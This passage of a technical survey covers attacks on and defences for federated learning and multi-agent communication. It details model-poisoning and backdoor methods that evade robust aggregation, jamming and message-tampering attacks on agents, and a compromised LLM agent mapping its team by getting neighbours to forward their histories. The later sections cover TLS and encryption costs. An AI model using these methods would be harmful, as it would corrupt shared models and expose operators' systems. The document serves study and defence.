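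Later studies have tested only parts of this attack. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), where vehicles learn from one another without a server, jamming the best-performing vehicles did more harm than jamming vehicles at random. This supports the idea that choosing victims carefully matters, but the attacker chose them by their general performance, not by their effect on one class.

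### Picking the useful clients more often

Severi and colleagues also proposed a defence called up-sampling. The server runs the same scoring method with its own examples of the class, then picks the highest-scoring clients more often. With $n$ clients, of whom $k_S$ score highly, each high scorer's share of the picks becomes $\lambda/n$, and everyone else's becomes

$$\frac{n-k_S\lambda}{n^2-k_S n}$$

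The tests used $\lambda = 2$. With 60 clients and 15 high scorers, each high scorer gets 1/30 of the picks and each other client gets 1/90, so a round of ten contains about five high scorers instead of 2.5.

The server usually has an advantage over the attacker because it sees each client's update even when the link is encrypted. Secure aggregation removes this advantage but doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the combined model. The table shows percent accuracy on three DBPedia classes when traffic is encrypted and five clients are dropped.

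| Target class | No attack | Attack | Attack with up-sampling | The same, under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 12 | 84 | 81 |
| 1 | 87 | 22 | 97 | 96 |
| 9 | 60 | 12 | 94 | 91 |

Accuracy was higher than before the attack because up-sampling also compensates for having few clients that hold the class. The results don't include up-sampling without an attack, so they don't show how much damage remained. The gains were smaller on EMNIST. When nine clients held the class, the attack lowered accuracy from 66% to 52%, and up-sampling raised it to 76%, or to 67% under secure aggregation.

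To use this defence, the server has to know which class to protect and have examples of it. Picking some clients more often also gives information to anyone watching the traffic. In the example above, high scorers take part three times as often as the others, so a listener could find them by counting how often each client takes part, without the global model. The attacker in the tests ranked clients only by loss and didn't use this clue.

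Up-sampling also fails if the attacker adds poisoned updates. In these tests, malicious clients mislabelled their examples of the target class, trained on them, and multiplied the update by 10. The server averaged ten updates per round and applied a quarter of the average, so a single poisoned update could move the global model a quarter of the way to the attacker's version. Poisoning combined with dropping brought accuracy on all three DBPedia classes to zero.

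The usual remedy is clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a set limit. Under encryption, accuracy on all three classes was 5% or lower with either clipping or up-sampling alone, but using both restored it to between 76% and 95%. On EMNIST, with readable traffic and clipping, dropping seven clients lowered accuracy on the target class from 80% to 59%, poisoning through seven clients lowered it to 66%, and doing both lowered it to 40%.

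### Hiding a poisoned update among honest ones

Clipping limits updates that are too large. Robust aggregation instead replaces the plain average with a rule that ignores unusual updates. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates, then takes a trimmed mean of them.

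An attacker who has seen honest updates knows what these rules will accept. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a poisoned update doesn't have to be unusual to do harm. For each parameter, their attacker works out the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, then submits

$$\mu + z\sigma$$

with a small $z$. Suppose honest clients want to change a parameter by +0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. An attacker who submits −0.02 is only one standard deviation from the mean, and about 16% of honest clients would submit a value at least that low. Yet the submitted change points in the opposite direction. Repeated over many parameters and rounds, such changes can stop a model from learning.

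To choose $z$, the attacker works out how many honest workers it needs, in addition to the corrupted ones, to control the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted, it needs two more for a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues therefore calculate $z = 1.75$, the point that 2 out of 50 values, or 4%, would exceed. This is somewhat optimistic, because only 26 workers are honest and on average only about one of them would exceed it. Using 2 out of 26 gives a $z$ of about 1.4. Their experiments used at most 1.5.

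They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of them corrupted, and $z = 1$. Accuracy was about 60% without an attack. The attack reduced it by two thirds with Krum, by half with Bulyan and by 45% with trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, with a 28% drop, because the honest majority diluted the poisoned values. But a server can't rely on plain averaging, because it has no protection against a single enormous update.

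The same method can plant a backdoor, which is a targeted attack because it affects only inputs with a chosen mark. The attacker trains a model to assign any picture with a bright square in one corner to a chosen class, then limits each parameter to the plausible range. With 24% of workers corrupted and a $z$ of only 0.2, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified 81 to 95% of marked pictures under the three defences. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 52 to 56%, which might not alarm an operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect.

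### How much eavesdropping helps a poisoner

Baruch and colleagues claimed that the attacker doesn't need to see everyone's updates. If all workers' data come from the same source, the corrupted workers can train honestly first and use their own results to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Twelve corrupted workers would typically estimate $\sigma$ to within about 20%, but two would typically be off by about 60%. Overheard updates are therefore most useful when the attacker controls few workers, or when workers' data differ so much that a few workers don't represent the rest.

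An eavesdropper can submit the poisoned update by enrolling or compromising a client, or by replacing an honest client's message on an unauthenticated link, as the outside attacker in *Thermo-FL* (2026) does.

Some later attacks depend on eavesdropping. In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker overhears the honest clients' models and the global model, learns how the honest models relate to one another, and crafts poisoned models without any training data. In a follow-up, *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (2024), the attacker's knowledge depends on how much it can overhear.

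Cai, Li and colleagues applied a similar method to language models in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026). Two malicious clients joined five honest ones, saw some of the honest updates, and learned which parameters tend to change together. They then searched for the most harmful update whose size and direction stayed within the server's limits. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, the attack reduced accuracy by about 10% for DistilBERT, 26% for Pythia and 5.8% for Qwen2.5.

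The study also found that a server could spot the 2019 attack's poisoned updates. Honest updates each differ from the average in their own way, but the poisoned ones lay much closer to it and resembled the other updates too strongly. When Cai and colleagues removed the part of their own method that learns how parameters change together and built updates from the honest average instead, these updates lay about 60% closer to the average than honest ones did. The full method's updates overlapped with honest ones in both distance from the average and similarity to other updates. This overlap is the main evidence that their attack is hard to detect, but a server that checks other properties might still catch it.

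An attacker may not need to overhear anyone, though. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each malicious client works alone and sees only its own data and the global models it receives. The client computes an honest update, then shifts it in the opposite direction. It decides how far to shift by measuring how much the global model changes between rounds. Once training has settled, these changes are about as large as the differences between honest clients' models, so they indicate how large a shift will look normal.

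The table shows the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, that each attack caused when 20% of the clients were malicious. SignGuard and FLAME are newer defences that filter out suspicious updates, and Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Lost to the 2019 attack | Lost to XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 87% | 39 | 77 |
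| Trimmed mean | 80% | 39 | 51 |
| Median | 82% | 19 | 26 |
| Multi-Krum | 82% | 22 | 22 |
| SignGuard | 84% | 5 | 28 |
| FLAME | 84% | 62 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 80% | 9 | 9 |

Mouri and colleagues write that the 2019 attack is ineffective in most cases once the server uses a defence. That holds for many of their tests, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still lowered accuracy by 39 points against trimmed mean and 62 against FLAME. Newer defences weren't always better. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, XFED lowered accuracy by 12 points against the median but 79 against FLAME.

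FLTrust was the only defence that held up against XFED on every data set, losing between 2 and 9 points. The server trains on a small trusted data set and rejects updates that point away from its own result. The trusted examples don't have to come from clients, so FLTrust can avoid Mouri and colleagues' objection that a server in federated learning shouldn't hold client data. The server might use public data or pay people to produce examples, although poor examples would make the check less reliable.

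XFED lowers overall accuracy instead of targeting one class, so these figures measure how well an attack gets past the defences, not how precisely it can target a class. They also don't show that eavesdropping is useless to an attacker, because in this comparison the 2019 attack could use only malicious clients' updates, not overheard honest ones. Measuring the value of overheard updates would require running the same attack with and without them, which neither 2026 study did. The results do show that encrypting the links won't stop a client that legitimately receives the global model from poisoning it.

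Peer-to-peer learning has no central server to filter updates, so each agent has to protect itself. Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, point out that encryption does little against attacks of this kind, and that trimmed means need many connections between agents and a known limit on the number of attackers. In their alternative, a setting between 0 and 1 determines how strongly each agent favours its own data over what its neighbours send. When more than 10% of agents were malicious, this improved accuracy by up to 78% over the standard method. At a setting of 1, an agent ignores its neighbours, so it is protected from their poisoned updates but learns nothing from them.

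## Listening to agents that exchange messages while they act

After training, agents often keep exchanging messages to coordinate their actions. These messages can reveal what an agent is about to do, so an opponent can use them just by reacting in time, without altering anything or copying a model.

### How agents develop a code

Reinforcement learners without a shared language have to develop one. At first, an agent's messages are arbitrary numbers that depend on what it observes. If a message happens to help the receiver act well, both agents earn more reward, and training makes the sender more likely to send that message in similar situations. In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), agents learn what to send purely by trial and error, which is slow because the sender gets no direct feedback on its messages. DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) passes gradients from the receiver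 back through the channel, so the sender learns how a slightly different number would have changed the receiver's choice.

Neither method hides what the messages mean. A listener who can also watch the agents can match each message to what happens next. If a robot turns left after every positive number and right after every negative one, a few dozen observations are enough to learn the code.

### Predators that the prey can hear

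Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much being overheard reduces a team's performance. Two simulated predators chased two prey. Each predator had to catch a particular prey, but only its teammate knew which one, so they had to tell each other. Each message was a single number, and the predators learned the code with a variant of DIAL. They earned more reward the closer they stayed to their targets. The table shows averages over five training runs for each set-up, and values nearer zero are better.

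| Set-up | Mean reward over training | Best reward in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Each predator sees its own target | −50.9 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.5 | −17.6 |
| Messages the prey can hear | −129.2 | −24.0 |
| No messages | −119.8 | −43.6 |

Over the whole of training, predators that the prey could hear did no better than silent ones, as the gap between them is small compared with the standard deviations of about 70. At their best, they did much better than silent predators, though being overheard removed about a quarter of the benefit of communicating (6.4 of 26 points). The messages distinguished the two targets whether or not the prey could hear them, so the code worked, and Vanneste and colleagues attribute the difference to the listening prey.

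The first measure includes early training and the second uses only the best moment of each run, so neither shows how a fully trained team performs against a fully trained listener. The prey also learned alongside the predators, heard all their messages, and was rewarded for using them well. An outsider who arrives later has to work out the code from recordings, which takes longer when the messages convey more than which of two targets to chase.

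### Choosing the message, the agent and the moment

An active interceptor can alter messages as well as react to them. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, developed a way to find the alterations that do the most damage. Their attacker has white-box access to the agents and changes some of the messages that one agent receives. It first scores how sensitive agent $i$ is to the message from agent $j$:

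$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

Here $m_{ij,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message, and $L_i$ is a loss the attacker chooses, such as one that pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst. Suppose an agent receives three messages with gradients of (0.1, −0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0, −0.1). The scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, so the attacker alters the second message. The attacker targets the agent whose highest-scoring messages have the largest total score, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold.

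Standen and colleagues tested this in five simulated games, with two kinds of message and three attack rates. Their methods improved attacks in half of the thirty scenarios. The damage was greatest in a traffic game in which up to 20 vehicles crossed four junctions and shared everything they observed. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per game. With attacks in about half of the time steps, the new methods raised this to 18, and the best older rule for choosing when and whom to attack raised it to 15. But at the highest attack rate, the older rule caused 22 collisions and the new methods 14 or 15.

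Timing and the choice of victim greatly affected the number of collisions. Two of the older rules altered randomly chosen messages in the same way and differed only in when and whom they attacked. At the middle attack rate, one caused 15 collisions, while the other caused only 0.16, hardly more than no attack, even though it changed the victim's action every time.

Attacks on RIAL messages had much less effect. In the same traffic game, no method raised collisions above 0.67. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, and the nearest valid RIAL messages were 2 apart, so it could distort a message but not replace it with another valid one. An interceptor on an unprotected link could replace it, so this result doesn't show that learned codes are safe. Some attacks improved the agents' performance, which suggests that the agents weren't fully trained.

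This attack needs the agents' networks and the power to alter messages, and listening provides neither. Listening can provide the networks' inputs if the agents share all their observations, so a listener who had already copied the networks could calculate the scores at every moment. RIAL agents send one of only four symbols, which doesn't reveal enough for this. A listener without the networks could still look for patterns, such as messages that regularly come just before two vehicles meet. Standen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who relies on such patterns.

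### Working out who reports to whom

In a team of language-model agents, one agent might plan the work, several others research or write, and a final one combine the results. The team's topology is the map of which agent passes its output to which. An attacker who learns the topology can see which agents are worth attacking, such as one that combines everyone's work. The owner may also want to keep the topology from competitors, having spent a lot of effort designing it.

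The content of the messages can reveal the topology because agents reuse the facts, wording and mistakes they receive. If a researcher agent reports that sales fell by 12%, and a writer agent then explains "the 12% drop" while a third agent never mentions it, the researcher probably sends messages to the writer. An attack called CIA measures how similar agents' outputs are in meaning. An attacker can also give the messages to a language model and ask it how likely each link is.

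An outsider on the network can often learn who talks to whom from packet addresses, which is easier than inferring it from message contents. This works when the agents run on different machines and contact each other directly, even if the contents are encrypted. Inference from contents matters more when the agents share a machine or send everything through a central hub.

The attacker's access varies widely between studies of topology inference. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), the attacker uses the team's public interface to ask the agents about their roles and whom they exchange messages with. In *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls one agent, knows which agents take part, and has labelled conversations from a similar team. It uses these conversations to train a classifier that recognizes each agent by how it writes. Across four sets of tasks, the classifier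 identified the sender of a message with an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.98. In the active version of the attack, the compromised agent then maps the rest of the team by trying to make its neighbours forward their message histories and pass the request on. In the passive version, it only reads the messages it receives, and a model trained on other teams' topologies predicts the links it can't see.

*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker already has all the agents' messages in order. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can only submit queries and read the final answers, but can word the queries so that the answers include some of the agents' intermediate work. The table gives F1 scores for the inferred links. The studies used different teams and tasks, so the scores can't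 be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker has | F1 for links | Could an outside eavesdropper do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Web Weaver*, active | Control of one agent, labelled conversations | 0.87–1.00 | No |
| *Web Weaver*, passive | The messages one agent receives, labelled conversations | 0.79–0.82 | Yes, on a readable link, with suitable examples |
| CIA, as tested in *Illusion* | All messages, in order | Over 0.87, or 0.62 with the defence | Yes, if it can read every link |
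| CIA, as tested by He and colleagues | Queries and final answers | 0.39–0.52 with the defence | Not by listening, but any user could try |

An eavesdropper on one agent's incoming link would see the same messages as an attacker who had compromised that agent to run the passive version of *Web Weaver*. The eavesdropper would still need labelled conversations between agents with similar roles, which are easier to get if the team of agents is a widely used product than if a company built it privately.

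### Hiding the structure of a team

*Illusion* protects the topology by adding fake links. It starts with links that wouldn't create a loop and has a language model write instructions for plausible messages to send over them. It then tests how much each message changes the receiver's answer and adds the least disruptive links one at a time, normally up to three. If the team's final answers or accuracy change too much, it drops the latest link and stops.

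Three fake links lowered CIA's F1 score by about 30% and added around 1,000 tokens of text. Three more lowered it by only another 16% and added about as much text again. In 16 of 18 tests, Cheung and colleagues could rule out an accuracy loss of more than five percentage points. In the other two, both on hard science questions, accuracy fell by about two points, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a loss that large. Attackers who tried to filter out the fake messages did worse, because they also discarded many real ones.

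An attacker's F1 score can fall even when the attacker finds every real link. For example, a chain of five agents has four real links, and an attacker who finds all four but also believes in three fake ones scores only 0.73. The F1 score also doesn't measure whether the attacker can still pick out the agent most worth attacking, which matters most to the owner.

MIRAGE, a defence from He and colleagues, rewords the intermediate work that a query can expose. The reworded version hides some real links and hints at false ones, while the agents go on using the real topology. In the tests that produced the F1 scores above, attacks still ranked a real link above a non-existent one 64% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the agents were simply instructed to resist such queries, attacks achieved F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.69. He and colleagues report only minor losses in accuracy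 with MIRAGE, but rewording takes computing time. With five candidate rewordings per agent, a team of seven would generate 35 extra texts per query.

This defence doesn't protect against an eavesdropper, because the original messages still cross the real links. The fake messages in *Illusion* do cross the links, so they can mislead a listener too. Encrypting the links would hide the content from the listener, but it wouldn't stop a user from extracting the topology through queries.

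### Learning to speak in front of a listener

Agents can also learn a code while an adversary tries to break it. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, tested this with a speaker, a friendly listener and an adversary that hears every message. The speaker and listener share a random key that changes every game. Their reward is 0 if the listener and the adversary decode equally well, and 1 if the listener is always right and the adversary always wrong. If the adversary guessed at random, a listener that is always right would earn the pair 0.5 on average.

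The agents learned partly from stored experience, in which old messages used an outdated code. Ahilan and Dayan's method replaces each old message with the one the speaker would send now, so the agents adapt faster. When only the allies used it, they scored above 0.5, but they ignored the key and still did very well when the researchers removed it. They had learned the adversary's habits and sent messages that misled it. When only the adversary used the method, the allies did worse. When neither side used it and there was no key, the allies scored zero.

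The allies therefore kept their secret only by changing the code faster than the adversary could follow. Once they stop learning, the code is fixed, and a patient adversary can work it out from recordings. If the friendly listener doesn't use a key, anyone who learns the same decoding rule can read the messages just as well. With encryption, an attacker who knows the method and records every message still can't read them without the key. A learned code may slow down a casual listener, but it can't replace encryption.

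### Adding noise to the messages

An agent can protect private facts by adding noise to its messages before sending them. Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *DPMAC*, use noise to provide differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of private data can affect what others see. Their introductory example is a game in which each agent holds a private bit, 0 or 1, and everyone tries to work out the total. With probability $p$, an agent sends the result of a coin flip, and otherwise it sends its real bit. The privacy parameter $\epsilon$, which is smaller for stronger privacy, determines how often it flips:

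$$p = \frac{2}{e^{\epsilon}+1}$$

At $\epsilon = 1$, $p$ is about 0.54, so the bit an agent sends is correct 73% of the time. If 60 of 100 agents hold a 1, then on average 54.6 of the 100 will send a 1. A receiver who knows $p$ subtracts the 27 ones expected from coin flips and divides by 0.46, which gives 60. The estimate is right on average but typically off by about 10, and each agent's own bit remains uncertain.

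The full method, DPMAC, applies the same idea to learned messages. Each agent adds noise before sending, so an eavesdropper gets only the noisy version. The agents also learn to choose messages that remain useful despite the noise. Zhao and colleagues tested DPMAC on three simulated tasks against noisy versions of two older communication methods, TarMAC and I2C. At $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and 1, agents using the older methods did worse than agents that didn't communicate, while agents using DPMAC did at least as well as the silent agents in most cases. At $\epsilon$ = 0.01, DPMAC still worked well on two of the tasks but got clearly worse on the third, a predator-prey game.

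Noise can't hide a plan from an eavesdropper while revealing it to a teammate, because both receive the same message. If noise kept the prey from learning which of them a predator was supposed to catch, that predator wouldn't know either. Noise is better suited to hiding details that the team doesn't need, such as a car owner's daily routine. Repetition also weakens the protection. If an agent in the example sent its bit 25 times with new coin flips, a listener who took the most frequent value would be right about 99% of the time. The privacy limit therefore has to cover all the messages an agent sends during a task together.

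### When sending a message gives something away

Even if encryption hides a message's content, a listener may learn something from the fact that an agent sent it. Suppose two patrol robots contact each other only when one of them detects an intruder, which happens in 5% of time steps. An intruder who picks up a transmission knows that a robot has detected someone. If the robots also send meaningless messages in 20% of the quiet steps, only about 21% of their messages follow a real detection, but they send almost five times as many. Sending a message in every step would hide detections completely but take 20 times the original number of messages.

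*Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System* (Kartik, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game between two agents and an adversary. At each step, the agents decide whether to share what they know, which carries a penalty, and then how to act. The adversary may read their messages, see only that they communicated, or read imperfectly encrypted messages. The agents can make both decisions partly at random, so that the adversary can't predict them.

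Kartik and colleagues show how to find the strategy with the lowest cost against the worst possible adversary by working backwards from the last step. With encryption, each agent can decide using only its own current state, the states that the two agents last successfully exchanged, and everything the adversary knows. This makes the calculation easier, but it can still be hard for a large system. The work is purely theoretical and reports no measured performance. It also assumes that the agents know everything the adversary knows. Defenders rarely know what an eavesdropper has recorded, so they would have to assume that it detects every transmission.

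## Encrypting the links

Encryption protects only the links where someone has turned it on, and some of the most widely used training software leaves it off.

### Links that are open by default

PyTorch is a widely used library for training neural networks, and its distributed functions carry gradients and parameters between machines. According to the *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6, these functions send messages unencrypted and have no authorization, for performance reasons. They also accept connections from anywhere and execute whatever work they receive. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run their own code on the training machines, which is much worse than eavesdropping. The developers intend these functions only for closed internal networks and don't treat this behaviour as a vulnerability.

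vLLM, which runs trained language models across several machines, builds on PyTorch's functions. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all communication between machines is insecure by default and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. The exposed traffic includes the model's cache of intermediate results. The model computes this cache from users' text, so it may be as sensitive as the activations from which researchers have recovered whole prompts.

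An isolated network is a reasonable substitute for encryption inside one locked room, but a cable that leaves the room may not be isolated. Synacktiv's *Defend against vampires with 10 gbps network encryption* (2024) describes a private fibre that connects two buildings through shared wiring closets with almost no physical security.

Federated frameworks have to work across organizations, and most encrypt by default. The table below draws on Flower's *Enable TLS connections*, NVIDIA FLARE's *Communication Security*, Open Federated Learning's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* and P2PFL's *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*. It also covers Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that AI agents from different companies use to exchange tasks.

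| Software | Encryption | Who proves their identity |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch distributed functions | None | Nobody |
| vLLM, between machines | None | Nobody |
| Flower | On, unless the operator chooses `--insecure` | The server, and clients if the operator adds this |
| NVIDIA FLARE | On, except in the simulator | Both ends |
| Open Federated Learning | On, but a setting can disable it | Both ends |
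| P2PFL (no server) | The operator has to turn on mutual TLS | Both ends, once it is on |
| A2A | Required in production | The server, if the client checks, and the client |

Flower's encryption guide builds on an earlier tutorial that uses `--insecure`, so an operator who stops after the tutorial has an unencrypted system despite the safe default. Connections between Flower's own processes also remain unencrypted unless the operator configures them. This matters little when the processes share a machine, but much more when they run on separate ones.

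### How two machines agree on a key

The federated frameworks in the table use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. In the current version, TLS 1.3, a connection normally begins like this:

1. The client picks a random secret number, computes a public value from it, and sends the public value to the server.
2. The server does the same. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public value, which gives both the same shared secret. They derive keys from it and encrypt everything from then on.
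3. The server sends a certificate, in which an authority that the client trusts confirms the server's name and public key. It also signs a record of the conversation with the matching private key. The client checks the certificate, the name and the signature.
4. If the server asks for it, the client proves its identity in the same way. This is called mutual TLS.
5. The two sides exchange their data in encrypted pieces, each with a tag that depends on the key, the contents and the position in the sequence. The receiver rejects any piece that someone has altered, repeated or moved.

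After the first two steps, a listener has seen both public values but still can't compute the secret. Suppose both sides use the base 5 and keep only remainders after division by 23. The client picks 7 and sends $5^7 \bmod 23 = 17$. The server picks 3 and sends $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$. The client then computes the secret as $10^7 \bmod 23 = 14$, and the server gets the same value from $17^3 \bmod 23 = 14$. With numbers this small, a listener who has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10 could find the exponents by trying them all. Real systems use much larger numbers or a similar calculation on elliptic curves, and no known method can recover the numbers the two sides picked on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

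Both sides pick new secrets for each connection and delete them afterwards. Someone who records a hospital's updates for a year and then steals the server's private key can impersonate the server from then on, but can't decrypt the recordings. This property is called forward secrecy. Older versions of TLS also let the client encrypt the secret with the server's permanent public key, so someone who stole the matching private key could decrypt every recording. TLS 1.3 removed that method, but TLS 1.2 still allows it, and A2A's guidance accepts TLS 1.2. An operator who has to support TLS 1.2 should disable the method.

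### Why both ends should prove their identity

Key agreement alone protects against an eavesdropper but not against an active interceptor, who can agree on one key with the client and another with the server, then read and alter everything they send each other. The server's certificate prevents this, because the interceptor can't sign with the server's private key. If the client didn't check the certificate, an interceptor could also send it the rewritten model that Diana and colleagues used to isolate individual records.

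The client's certificate protects the server and the other clients. In Severi and colleagues' attack on encrypted traffic, the attacker obtained the global model by enrolling a device. The server in Open Federated Learning rejects a connection if the name on the certificate isn't on its approved list, so a stranger can't enrol a device in a group of hospitals. Client certificates help much less in an open system of phones, where the attacker can enrol legitimately, and they don't stop an approved hospital from sending poisoned updates.

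In peer-to-peer learning, every agent acts as both client and server, so P2PFL gives each agent a certificate for both roles. Someone has to issue, renew and revoke these certificates for the whole group. This brings back a central authority in a system designed to avoid one, although that authority never sees the updates.

### Where to encrypt

TLS encrypts data inside the application. Encryption can also happen in a network tunnel, in the link hardware, or in the connections between graphics chips (GPUs) within a server.

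| Where | What someone tapping the link still sees | Who holds the keys | Measured speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (TLS) | Addresses, sizes, timing | The training program, or a proxy in front of it | Up to 13.9 GB/s per processor core |
| Network tunnel (IPsec, WireGuard) | The addresses of the tunnel's two ends, sizes, timing | The operating system or a gateway | About 6 Gbit/s on one core |
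| Link hardware (MACsec) | Hardware addresses, sizes, timing | Network cards and switches | 196 Gbit/s |
| GPU interconnect | Volume and timing of transfers | The GPUs | Training 11–13% slower, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The figures come from different equipment, so they don't show which method is faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the first figure, an upper limit on the speed of the encryption algorithm AES-256-GCM on a server processor. At that speed, encrypting a 47 MB update takes about 3.4 milliseconds, while sending it over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes 3.8 seconds. A phone encrypts more slowly, but the transfer would still take most of the time. TLS slows ordinary federated learning too little to justify leaving it off.

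The tunnel figure comes from Red Hat, a Linux company, which tested a single stream of data on a 10 Gbit/s link with encryption in software. A tunnel is useful for software that can't encrypt its own messages, such as PyTorch's distributed functions. A tunnel between two gateways also hides which machines behind them are communicating, but the traffic between each gateway and its training machines remains readable.

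MACsec encrypts each Ethernet frame as it enters a cable and decrypts it at the other end. Special hardware can do this at the full speed of the link, and the training software doesn't need any changes. But every switch along the path decrypts the traffic before passing it on, so an attacker who has compromised a switch can read all the traffic that passes through it. TLS between the training programs also protects the traffic from compromised switches.

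Large clusters may need several layers of encryption. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet, a networking standard for AI clusters.

### The cost inside a training server

GPUs in the same server exchange far more data than federated clients do, over a fast connection that NVIDIA calls NVLink. Encrypting this connection protects the data from someone who probes the hardware or controls the host's software. This encryption is part of confidential computing, which isolates a program from the operator of the machine it runs on.

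Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, trained models with and without confidential computing on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Of the three models below, two are dense and have 41 billion parameters each. The third is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 43 billion parameters for each token.

| Training run | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
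| Dense model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

With a 13% slowdown, a 30-day training run takes almost 34 days. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between the GPUs, and found that computation was almost unaffected. They say the loss is larger with 8-bit numbers because each step is shorter, so communication takes up more of it, but they measured a slightly longer unencrypted step with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Their headline range of 10 to 13% leaves out the 8-bit result.

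The reported loss of speed in operations that combine data from several GPUs is 10%, but the listed speeds give larger losses. The operation that sums gradients fell from 185 to 156 GB/s (16%), and the one that exchanges data between all GPUs fell from 149 to 130 GB/s (13%). Small messages slowed the most, with the delay for a short write rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that encryption would make training prohibitively slow. With encryption, training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption in software.

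Their explanation of why the number of messages matters is still useful. In ring all-reduce, $n$ GPUs combine their gradients in $2(n-1)$ stages, and in each stage every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. If a training step needs $k$ such exchanges, each GPU performs

$$4k(n-1)$$

cryptographic operations per step. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. When Lee and colleagues had PyTorch collect gradients into larger batches before sending them, the slowdown fell from 41.6 to about 3 times.

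For current hardware, the 2026 figures are better evidence because they come from measurements of the real encryption. The two studies divided the work between GPUs differently, so the new hardware may not explain the whole improvement. The 2026 results come from only one server, and larger training runs will have a different balance of computation and communication.

### The cost between servers and data centres

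Confidential computing causes a further problem when training spans several servers. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks this. The data must then pass through the CPU over an encrypted path, which reached about 10 GB/s per GPU in one of their tests and 3.5 GB/s in another. They did not measure training across servers.

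A rough calculation suggests that the detour would limit fast networks but not slow ones. Some clusters give each GPU a 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) network connection, and the detour would cut that to a fifth or less. The links in Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo run carried only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, or at most about 0.6 GB/s, which the detour could handle. Operators who trust the machines but not the cables can avoid the detour by encrypting in the network cards instead.

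Ordinary encryption should also be fast enough for links like these. Sending all 12 billion parameters of the Decoupled DiLoCo model at two bytes each takes about 32 seconds at the 6 Gbit/s that Red Hat measured on one core. *First Demonstration of 200 Gbps Regime Line-Rate Quantum-Secure MACsec Optical Links* (Cano Aguilera, Rubio Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports 196 Gbit/s with hardware acceleration, which would reduce the time to about one second. That was a demonstration, though, and there are few public measurements of encrypted training traffic on working links between data centres.

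### Recordings that someone may decrypt later

Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic if keys are later stolen, but not if someone finds a better way to solve the underlying mathematical problem. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the secret numbers from the public values in TLS's usual key agreement. An eavesdropper can therefore record encrypted updates now and reconstruct the training data if such a machine becomes available. The risk depends on how long the data stay sensitive. A patient's genetic data will still be sensitive in 15 years, whereas a company may not care by then if someone reads a superseded model.

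Post-quantum key agreement relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard even for quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST published the first such standard, ML-KEM, in 2024. Most systems combine it with the older method and derive the key from both, so an attacker has to break both. At the usual security level, ML-KEM adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the start of a connection, which is negligible next to a 14 MB update. The main encryption can stay the same, because quantum computers are much less of a threat to AES with 256-bit keys.

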